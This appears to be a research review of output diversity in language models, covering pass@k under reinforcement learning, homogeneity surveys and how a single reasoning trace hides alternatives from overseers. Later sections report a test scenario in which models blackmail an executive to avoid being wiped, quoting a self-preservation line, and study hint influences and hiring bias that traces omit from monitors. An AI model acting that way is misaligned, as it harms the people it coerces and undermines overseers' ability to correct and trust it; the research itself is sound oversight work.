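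Sampling more answers per problem may help more than adding training steps. ProRL's second version had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and *BroRL* (2025) continued its training with either 16 or 512 answers per problem. With 16, scores stagnated and then fell over about 134 hours, while with 512 they kept rising and passed the 16-answer run's final results within 98 hours. This fits the theory that small groups of answers miss rare successes. If a method succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of including a success, and a group of 512 has a 92% chance. However, higher scores don't by themselves show that the model solves more problems at large k.

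*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several steps and found a gain at larger k in one category of tasks. The trained model was slightly behind the base model at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%), overtook it near k = 4 and led by about 4 points at k = 64. This is the reverse of the usual crossover, although the base model might still catch up with more than 64 attempts.

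### New abilities behind a falling average

Chen and colleagues argue that a model may have learned to solve some new problems even when its average pass@k falls. They tracked the problems that a 7B base model failed in all 256 attempts. During RLVR, the model began solving a sizeable minority of these, mostly early on, but stopped solving a larger number of problems it had previously solved. They attribute the fall in pass@k to overtraining.

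This reasoning is valid and counts against Yue and colleagues' strongest conclusion. Its supporting observation is less certain, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts. Some abilities that seem new are therefore old ones that the first test missed. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by using larger samples and still found gains, but not many.

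The gains may also be temporary. In a DAPO run that Wu and colleagues followed, the model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through training and ended at 66.7%.

The same team trained one base model on one dataset, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning kept or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead at one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but far behind at 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). Learning from these problems therefore doesn't have to cause the losses. However, Nguyen and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning can also lower pass@k, so it can't be assumed to avoid them.

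### Larger models and frontier systems

The losses may be smaller in larger models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 1.5B models kept 93% to 94% of the questions they could solve before RLVR, the 7B language models kept 97% to 98%, and the 14B models kept 99%. But each model had its own training recipe, and the larger ones solved nearly every problem on several benchmarks, which left little room for change. Yue and colleagues' 32B model still showed a loss on Minerva.

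In *Ring-Zero*, a much larger test, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, with 63 billion active per token. They describe an early "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve expanded, and a long "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. They conclude that each side of the dispute is right about a different period of training.

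It is encouraging if the range of problems a model can solve holds steady during sharpening, since many smaller models lost coverage as training went on. But the total can stay the same while the model gains some problems and loses others. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model solved 12 questions before training and 12 after, but only 10 were the same. The result also comes from one training pipeline. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run this comparison on those companies' strongest models, because they don't release the base versions.

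These companies' systems, often run as teams of many agents, have nevertheless settled open problems in mathematics, so any narrowing the models underwent did not stop them from finding new results. A lucky guess can't explain a valid proof, because every step has to hold. These results make it hard to maintain that a base model's abilities set a low practical ceiling on what a trained system can do. However, the proofs don't show that RLVR created the ability, because nobody has reported how often the base models would find them.

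Benchmark comparisons are weak evidence of how many approaches a model keeps open, since one working approach is enough to solve a problem. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly but rarely found more than one colouring, so a highly capable model can still produce little variety. A team of agents can also get variety from outside the model, through different instructions, tools or intermediate results.

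Narrowing could matter most in large teams of agents. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of finding a proof, the team succeeds more than 99% of the time. If all the agents try the same wrong approach, adding more of them does not help.

### What pass@k can show about hypotheses

When pass@k falls on a problem at a large k, the combined probability of all successful routes has fallen. This is evidence that the model has lost access to a solution, but it doesn't show whether the model has stopped starting certain solutions or got worse at completing them.

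A stable or rising pass@k is even less informative about variety, because a model that goes from using five methods to using one keeps the same score at every k if it succeeds equally often. In Zhou and Li's 7B and 14B models, for example, first calculations became less varied even though pass@64 did not fall.

CoT-Pass@K has the same limitation, because it checks whether the reasoning is valid but not whether two valid traces differ. Both measures also start every attempt from the original question. They can't detect a second hypothesis that was still likely halfway through a trace, and they don't count reasonable hypotheses that turned out to be wrong. Detecting those requires sorting traces by method or resampling them from the middle.

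## Surveys of how alike models' answers are

When a problem has one right answer, models that agree on it may simply be accurate. Open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor about time, rule out that explanation because they have no single correct answer. The best-known survey using such questions, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and selected 100 for testing. It tested more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

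They compared answers by embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The average similarity among one model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when two Qwen models gave the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that developers may share training data or train on text that other models wrote.

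### How similar are two different ideas?

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different questions, and Jiang and colleagues offer them only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured how similar two answers to the same question are when their ideas differ. To tell ideas apart, they had a language model label each answer's main idea and, separately, grouped the answers' embeddings into clusters.

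| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |

A river metaphor and a thief metaphor can therefore score above 0.7 because they share a topic, a length and a style. Such shared features account for much, but not all, of the similarity in the original survey. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share for different-idea pairs. The comparison is inexact because the 61% comes from pairs written by a single model, while the different-idea pairs come from many models, so each model's own style may explain part of the gap.

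Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the survey's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In 2,150 answers from the original models, 90% used a river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of rare comparisons. The answers were very concentrated, but in one main group rather than the two the survey described. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried with newer models.

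Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. A similar gap between people and models on open questions is plausible, since people gave more varied solutions than models to the puzzles described earlier.

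### Similar meaning, different form

Embedding similarity also misses differences that people notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, and only 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form. A method that matches the two answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61 for meaning. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters scored its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

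Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open questions using 25 measures. They turned each measure into a distance, where a larger number means less alike, and calculated:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

N is 1 if answers from two models differ no more than two answers from one model. It is 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. Four of the measures show the range:

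| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of closing phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

They conclude that models say similar things in different words and keep their own habits of opening, closing and formatting an answer.

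The evidence for separate habits is strong, since the distance for closing phrases is three times as large between models as within one model. The evidence for a contrast between meaning and wording is weaker because it relies on random pairs that mostly answer different questions, the same weakness Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original survey. In raw distance, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from one model on the embedding measure, but only 12% further apart in shared word sequences, where two answers from the same model already have little in common.

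### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that the answers of models released over three years became significantly less varied, as measured by embedding similarity. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with the same kind of measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%, so the direction of the trend depends on the measure.

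Qiu and colleagues found that, overall, newer models repeat themselves more but resemble one another less. Distances between answers from the same model fell on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and distances between answers from different models rose on 14 of 21. Part of the rise in sentence-matching distance may come from length, because differences in length between models grew by 31.5% and the extra sentences in a longer answer often have nothing to match. The trend is based on 15 open-weight models of varying sizes, five from each of three years.

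*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, found that variety had grown, but it measured variety in factual claims. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompts for each topic. Another model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and two claims counted as the same if each implied the other. Each topic's score is the effective number of distinct claims, calculated from entropy in the same way as Yu and colleagues' effective number of methods. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, the researchers trimmed the models' samples to the same estimated level of completeness before comparing them.

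Variety rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. Web search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison, describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum because their sample of web pages was less complete than their samples from the models.

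Models gave more varied claims when they could draw on search results, and small models gave more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so settle on the same material. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes, since the score counts false claims as well as true ones.

The variety of claims can grow even as models repeat themselves more, because the two findings come from different tests. Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different prompts on each topic, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt. A newer model might give nearly the same answer each time it is given the same prompt but respond more to differences between prompts, though none of these studies tested this.

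### Which stage of training removes variety

If RLVR were the main reason models give similar answers, variety should fall most during that stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tests this with 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. The models come from three lines of training that share a base model. The Think line was fine-tuned on reasoning traces written by two other models, and the Instruct line on direct answers from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, followed by RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

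The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt, removed any reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

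The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss of variety at the first stage means that training on broader data restored some of it.

On average, RLVR made little difference to variety in any line. Its effect was large on grade-school mathematics, where it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. These results fit the earlier evidence of narrowing on problems with checkable answers, but they count against RLVR as the main cause of similar answers to open questions. The RL-Zero result is of limited use as a comparison because those models solved at most 61% of the grade-school problems, while the finished Think model solved 93%. Enough reinforcement learning to make them equally capable might have reduced their variety more.

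Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. In story writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, the Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's variety, while a language model acting as judge rated their stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time.

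Preference training also makes different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another series from the Allen Institute for AI. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about nine-tenths of the drop after fine-tuning happened during DPO. The two series may share training data, and other developers' models could behave differently.

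### Chat formatting and reward models

A model's answers can become less varied without any change to its weights. Chat models receive each request inside a template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When they asked one model for a random news item 1,024 times, the stories covered sport, health, politics and other subjects without the template, but nearly all were about science with it.

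Yun and colleagues found that a model used without its template also wrote worse answers. But they then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without a template. The version without one gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks, and a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer, scored its answers higher. The extra variety therefore did not have to come from poor answers.

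Reward models could contribute to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers. When people considered answers about equally good, reward models' scores matched the human ratings much less closely than usual. Training on these scores could therefore push a model to favour one of several equally good answers, but Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

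### Reasoning models and direct answers

The Olmo 3 comparison offers little evidence that reasoning models end up with less varied answers. The finished Think model kept slightly more of the base model's variety than the Instruct model did, and was ahead on 11 of the 15 tasks. When the researchers made the Think model answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but variety hardly changed. However, the two models share an early stage of training, which may hide a difference between the formats.

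Reasoning helped on one simple task in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, in which Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick numbers at random. With reasoning off, Qwen3 chose 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Turning reasoning on made its choices less skewed, though still far from random.

Reasoning models look narrower at the level of single tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average token entropy and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. At the settings used to test accuracy, it was 1.23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 1.28 for the ordinary chat version. The reasoning model was also narrower when the texts were cut to the same length, so its longer answers do not explain the difference.

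A small branching factor still allows enormous variety in a long text. At 1.23 options per token, a 1,000-token trace has as much entropy as a choice among about 10⁹⁰ equally likely texts, while a 200-token answer at 1.28 options per token has as much as a choice among about 10²¹. These counts don't measure how many different ideas the texts contain.

The large surveys add little here. Qiu and colleagues, for example, switched reasoning off in the models that allowed it.

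### Do forking tokens explain the similarity?

The surveys of open questions compare finished answers, so they cannot show where in the text the alternatives disappeared. Yang and colleagues come closer to locating this by measuring token entropy in chat models and their base models. They found that instruction and preference training reduced the branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token, two- to fivefold overall. At the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, equivalent to going from 12 equally likely tokens to one token with a probability of about 95%.

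They then let a 70-billion-parameter base model write, but had a smaller chat model supply a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and afterwards the base model's branching factor dropped too. This suggests that the base model already had a narrow set of continuations for chat-style openings. The result resembles Zhou and Li's finding that training mostly changes how a model begins a solution. The template may work similarly, since Yun and colleagues found that it lowered token entropy over the first 50 tokens.

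Yang and colleagues argue that models also commit to a path later on. They restarted a reasoning model from the 25th and 200th tokens of its own answers and report a sharp drop in accuracy. But if a model continues its own randomly sampled text under the same settings, its average accuracy should stay the same. The drop must come from how they chose or restarted the answers, so it does not show that the model had lost its alternatives.

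Gu and colleagues' digit experiment shows most clearly that lower token entropy can mean less varied answers, because the first token is the whole answer. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning, and read off the probabilities. The base version of Olmo 3 7B gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the Think version gave 69% to 3 and 15% to 7. Entropy fell from 2.26 nats to 1.01, or from about 9.6 effective choices to 2.7. The experiment compares only the base and finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused the drop. It is also a special case, since few open questions depend on a single token.

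In *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) offer a theory for longer texts. They study diffusion language models, which start with every position blank and can fill them in any order. They define a fork token as one whose value sharply limits what the finished text can mean. One example is the line of a program that loads one of two statistics libraries. The program can work with either library, but it behaves slightly differently with each.

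These models usually fill in the positions they are most confident about first. This postpones the fork, and the tokens filled in around it may settle the choice before the model reaches it. Suppose the two libraries are equally likely at first, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the model first writes a function call that exists in only one of them, the entropy at the earlier line falls almost to zero.

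Olausson and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model, adding enough randomness to the order of filling raises the expected entropy at the fork. An even choice between two libraries that always give different meanings guarantees at least 0.693 nats of variety in meaning, while an even choice between synonyms guarantees none.

In tests with two diffusion models, generating tokens in the more random order recovered most of the pass@k lost with the confident order. The benchmarks covered mathematics and programming, where pass@k counts solved problems rather than different ideas. The mechanism also depends on postponing a fork, which a model that writes from left to right cannot do. A direct test of such models on open questions would involve replacing individual tokens, resampling the rest of each answer, and sorting the results by idea, before and after each training stage.

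## Alternatives that a single written trace does not show

An overseer (a person or automated monitor that reads a model's output) usually sees one trace, whereas researchers generate hundreds of continuations. Suppose a model investigates why a web server crashed and blames a memory leak, although a full disk would also fit the evidence. The overseer could miss the full-disk explanation in four ways, and each takes different evidence to detect.

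| What happened to the full-disk hypothesis | What the overseer needs to see it |
|---|---|
| The model wrote it down and then dropped it | The whole trace, not just the final answer |
| It was still likely, but the model happened to write something else | Many continuations from the same point |
| Training made it rare | An earlier version of the model, or a very large number of samples |
| The model's activations carried information about it, but the model never wrote it | The activations, and a tested method of reading them |

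In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank four levels of access to a model. The closest is its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token, followed by the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They warn that a summary may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, where dropped alternatives would appear. Their experiments cover only activations and raw traces, so they did not measure how much summaries leave out.

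### Alternatives written down and dropped

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured what an overseer misses by reading only the answer. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

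| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The trace-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also depended on the hint. The final answer, like the trace, usually mentioned a professor's opinion, but it seldom disclosed that the model was following an earlier answer.

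The word search probably overstates how often the traces discuss the hint, because its keywords include "source", "pattern" and "sequence", which can easily occur by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens. Some models might also have picked the same wrong answer without a hint. Even so, the difference between 55.4% and 0.5% is large enough to show that the answer omits much of what the trace contains. These percentages may not apply to dropped hypotheses, since a hint is an influence rather than a competing hypothesis.

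### Text written after the answer has settled

A trace can also make a model look more undecided than it is. If the model writes "wait, it could be the disk" when every continuation would still end with a diagnosis of a memory leak, the trace contains an alternative that the model would no longer settle on.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the correct answer internally with when its trace states that answer. They tested nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of a trace, they applied the model's final output layer to its intermediate activations to get a probability for the correct answer. They treated a probability above 0.3 as a sign of commitment and checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. The internal measure and the trace agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

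They then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal probability hardly changed while the model kept writing what looked like reasoning. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than the probabilities alone that much of this text had no effect on the answer.

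The results depended heavily on the task. Agreement was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic problems and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model has settled on a wrong one. A probability of 0.3 also need not mean commitment, since a model could give two options 0.5 each. Li, Yang and colleagues found similar agreement with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but resampling would test commitment more directly. If an answer has settled, nearly all continuations from that step should end in it.

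### How many samples it takes to see an alternative

If an alternative appears in a share p of continuations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent continuations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Probability of the alternative | Continuations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.005 | 598 |
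| 0.0005 | 5,990 |

For small probabilities, n is about 3/p. So if an alternative doesn't appear in 100 continuations, its probability could still be as high as about 3%.

The number of continuations needed also depends on where sampling starts. Suppose the model considers the disk in 20% of continuations from one particular point, but reaches a point like that in only a quarter of its attempts and never considers the disk otherwise. Starting from that point, 14 continuations are enough. Starting from the original question, the probability is 5%, so it takes 59. Someone investigating an incident would want to start from the point in the trace, because they are asking what this run could have done.

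The number of continuations needed also depends on the sampling settings. In an 80/20 choice between two tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises it from 14 to 50. Many systems also sample only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 95%. If one token has a probability of 99.5% and the alternative 0.5%, this rule removes the alternative, so no number of samples will reveal it.

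Checking one position with 598 continuations of 5,000 tokens each takes about 3 million tokens, and a trace may contain hundreds of positions worth checking.

### Resampling a decision to blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to explain why a model made a decision. The input fixes the computation that produces a single token, so researchers can study that computation directly. But a whole trace is only one sample from a very large set of possible traces, and we can't tell from reading it which of its sentences changed the outcome.

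The main example is an existing test scenario in which an AI assistant at a fictional company reads in the company's emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair. Their traces may include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which an overseer would naturally take as the motive.

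To test this, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. The basic measure of a sentence's importance is

importance = KL(outcomes with a different sentence ∥ outcomes with the original)

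As in *Thought Anchors*, the comparison counts only replacements that differ in meaning. But a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later, so removing it once has little effect. The researchers kept resampling whenever the idea came back, and defined its resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it out. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

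Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. When the idea was permanently removed, the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the continuations had led to blackmail, a divergence that small would change that share by two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had more effect. This difference appeared only after the researchers stopped ideas from returning. Under the basic measure, all types of sentence had seemed about equally important.

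Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences mostly rationalise the decision rather than cause it. They describe this as a null result, not proof that the models have no such motive. The emails about the shutdown also remain in the prompt, so removing a sentence about survival doesn't remove the reason for it. The experiment therefore shows only that writing the sentence made little difference.

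### Sentences the model could have written itself

Some of the continuations avoided blackmail, and the researchers tested what could lead the model to avoid it. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and some came from another model or from the same model in a different context. Others came from resampling the model at the insertion point and selecting sentences with the intended meaning.

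The sentences from elsewhere had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail, while the resampled ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. In the text right after the insertion, the model ignored 11% of the resampled sentences and 25% to 28% of the others. However, the resampled sentences were only slightly more likely to change the model's immediate plan (67% against 62% to 65%).

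This is a clear case of an alternative that was available to the model but absent from the original trace. The model could write a plausible sentence at that point and then act differently. Doubt itself may not have caused the change. A handwritten sentence may express only doubt, while one that the model writes may also mention a new plan, and the plan may be the cause. The experiment also selected sentences by meaning, so we can't infer from the size of their effect how often the model would write them.

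### Influences spread over many sentences

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied influences that the trace never mentions. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points over 100 attempts. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

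They then cut each trace after its first sentence, pasted that sentence after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. With the hint removed, it could influence the answer only through the sentences written when it was in the prompt.

The share of hinted answers rose as the researchers transplanted more of the trace. Some rise was inevitable because they had chosen traces that ended in the hinted answer. More informatively, the rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing it. If 40 sentences together raise the share from 30% to 90%, each adds an average of 1.5 percentage points. With 100 continuations, the sampling error is about 5 points, so a 1.5-point step would not stand out.

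Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many of the model's choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. Across all their traces, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. An overseer would have trouble noticing this in one trace, because a trace with seven uses of "Wait" looks ordinary even if the model normally writes it ten times. The count might also be lower partly because the traces are shorter, if a model stops sooner when it has been offered an answer.

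The result limits how much a search for forking tokens can help. An influence that changes the answer through dozens of small changes in probability may leave no decisive token.

Their study of job applications found a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. The researchers generated 500 traces for each version, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely. Sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to push the decision in the direction of the known bias (correlation 0.25). In a separate analysis, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for, on average, 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

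Each of these traces could look reasonable by itself. Suppose the model calls one candidate overqualified in 40% of traces and an identical candidate in 30%. Someone who reads one trace sees a plausible reason for rejection and can't know that the model would have been less likely to give that reason for the other candidate. An auditor would need about 350 traces per candidate for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

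Macar and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Their experiments cover only a few prompts. Resampling also takes a lot of compute, so the method is better suited to investigating a decision afterwards than to monitoring in real time.

### Alternatives that training made rare

If training lowers an alternative's probability from 0.2 to 0.005, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 598 continuations instead of 14, about 43 times as many. The 28 families of puzzle solutions that Zhou and Li's model stopped using during training are real examples. For any one family, zero occurrences in 320 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

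An overseer who wants to predict what the model will do may be able to ignore an option it takes once in 200 runs, unless that option is dangerous. But rare options may be what the overseer needs to judge whether the model has overlooked an explanation, because the full disk is still a possible cause of the crash even if the model seldom mentions it.

The overseer needs an earlier version of the model to show that training made an alternative rare. More samples from the trained model can't show this, because the alternative may have been just as rare from the start. An earlier version can also reduce the sampling needed to find alternatives. If the earlier version still raises the full disk in 20% of attempts, 14 samples from it will probably include that explanation. The overseer can then calculate how likely the trained model is to write the same text with one pass over it and no further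 sampling.

However, the calculation applies to only one wording of an idea. One of Zhou and Li's trained models gave the solver's wording almost no probability but still reached more than half of the solution families in its own words. A low probability for the earlier version's text is therefore a reason to sample further, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the idea. And overseers outside the company that trained a model often can't get its earlier versions.

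### Alternatives inside the model

Reading activations could in principle reveal an alternative without sampling. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the probability of each final answer at every token in ten responses to multiple-choice word problems. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict those probabilities from the activations at one token.

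The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and measured probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method of prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Give every answer the same probability | 1.53 |
| Always predict the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on the activations of another model reading the same text | 0.19 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.11 |

The other model, Gemma-2 2B, had no access to Llama's activations, yet it achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over always predicting the most common answer. Most of the information was therefore in the text. The remaining difference suggests that Llama's activations contain extra information about its eventual answer, but a more capable model than Gemma might have found that in the text too. The researchers tested the probes on tokens held out of training, apparently from the same ten answers. Neighbouring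 tokens usually have similar answer probabilities, so this is an easier test than predicting the outcome of a new problem.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model's answer by changing its activations. They averaged the activations from 500 attempts that reached a chosen answer, subtracted the average of 500 attempts that did not, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. In one problem, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Steering towards that answer worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and then almost stopped working. The same word had caused a sharp fall in the probability of the right answer.

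Across the tokens of this problem, the correlation between steering success and the answer's original probability was 0.57 on a logarithmic scale. This fits the idea that a model is easier to redirect while the alternative is still open. The steering tests covered only four problems, so they provide little evidence of how reliable the method would be for oversight.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for correct but unused alternatives. They trained small models to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy path that didn't work, and the three shared no intermediate points. The researchers took a model's activations after it had read the problem but before it answered, and compressed them into one of a limited set of codes. They then compared how much information the code shared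 with the unused correct path and with the decoy.

For models trained in the ordinary way, the ratio was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on longer ones. A ratio above 1 means the activations held more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The ratio doesn't show how much information they held, since 0.076 nats about one path and 0.01 about the other would also give 7.6. The measure is an average over many problems, so an overseer couldn't use it to find the unused path in a particular problem. The activations might also record which points connect to the goal without the model comparing two complete paths.

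*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) explains why such results are hard to interpret. Gemma 4 31B had to choose between two branches of a small network, A or B. Sion recorded the model's activations just before it answered and trained a probe to identify a particular point on the branch it would not choose. In a preregistered test on 293 pairs of related problems, the probe was right on both problems in 2.0% of pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple method that used features of the problem's text and the model's choice, but no activations, was right on both in 19.5% of pairs.

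That failure is weak evidence about the model. The probe couldn't even identify points that the prompt named explicitly, so it might have missed information that was there. An improved probe succeeded on 69% of pairs in exploratory tests, but it could have been reading the model's choice and inferring the alternative by elimination. Only two points were possible answers, one on each branch, and a method that identified the point on the chosen branch and then named the other one succeeded 82% of the time.

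Sion then built pairs of problems where elimination could not work. Within each pair, the model's choice and the list of points stayed the same, but a different point on the unchosen branch led to the reward. The probe passed checks on the chosen branch, where it identified a point from 12 options 89% of the time. On the unchosen branch it was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than chance (50%). Accuracy rose to 70% when the relevant rules appeared earlier in the problem, so the result depended on how the prompt presented the information.

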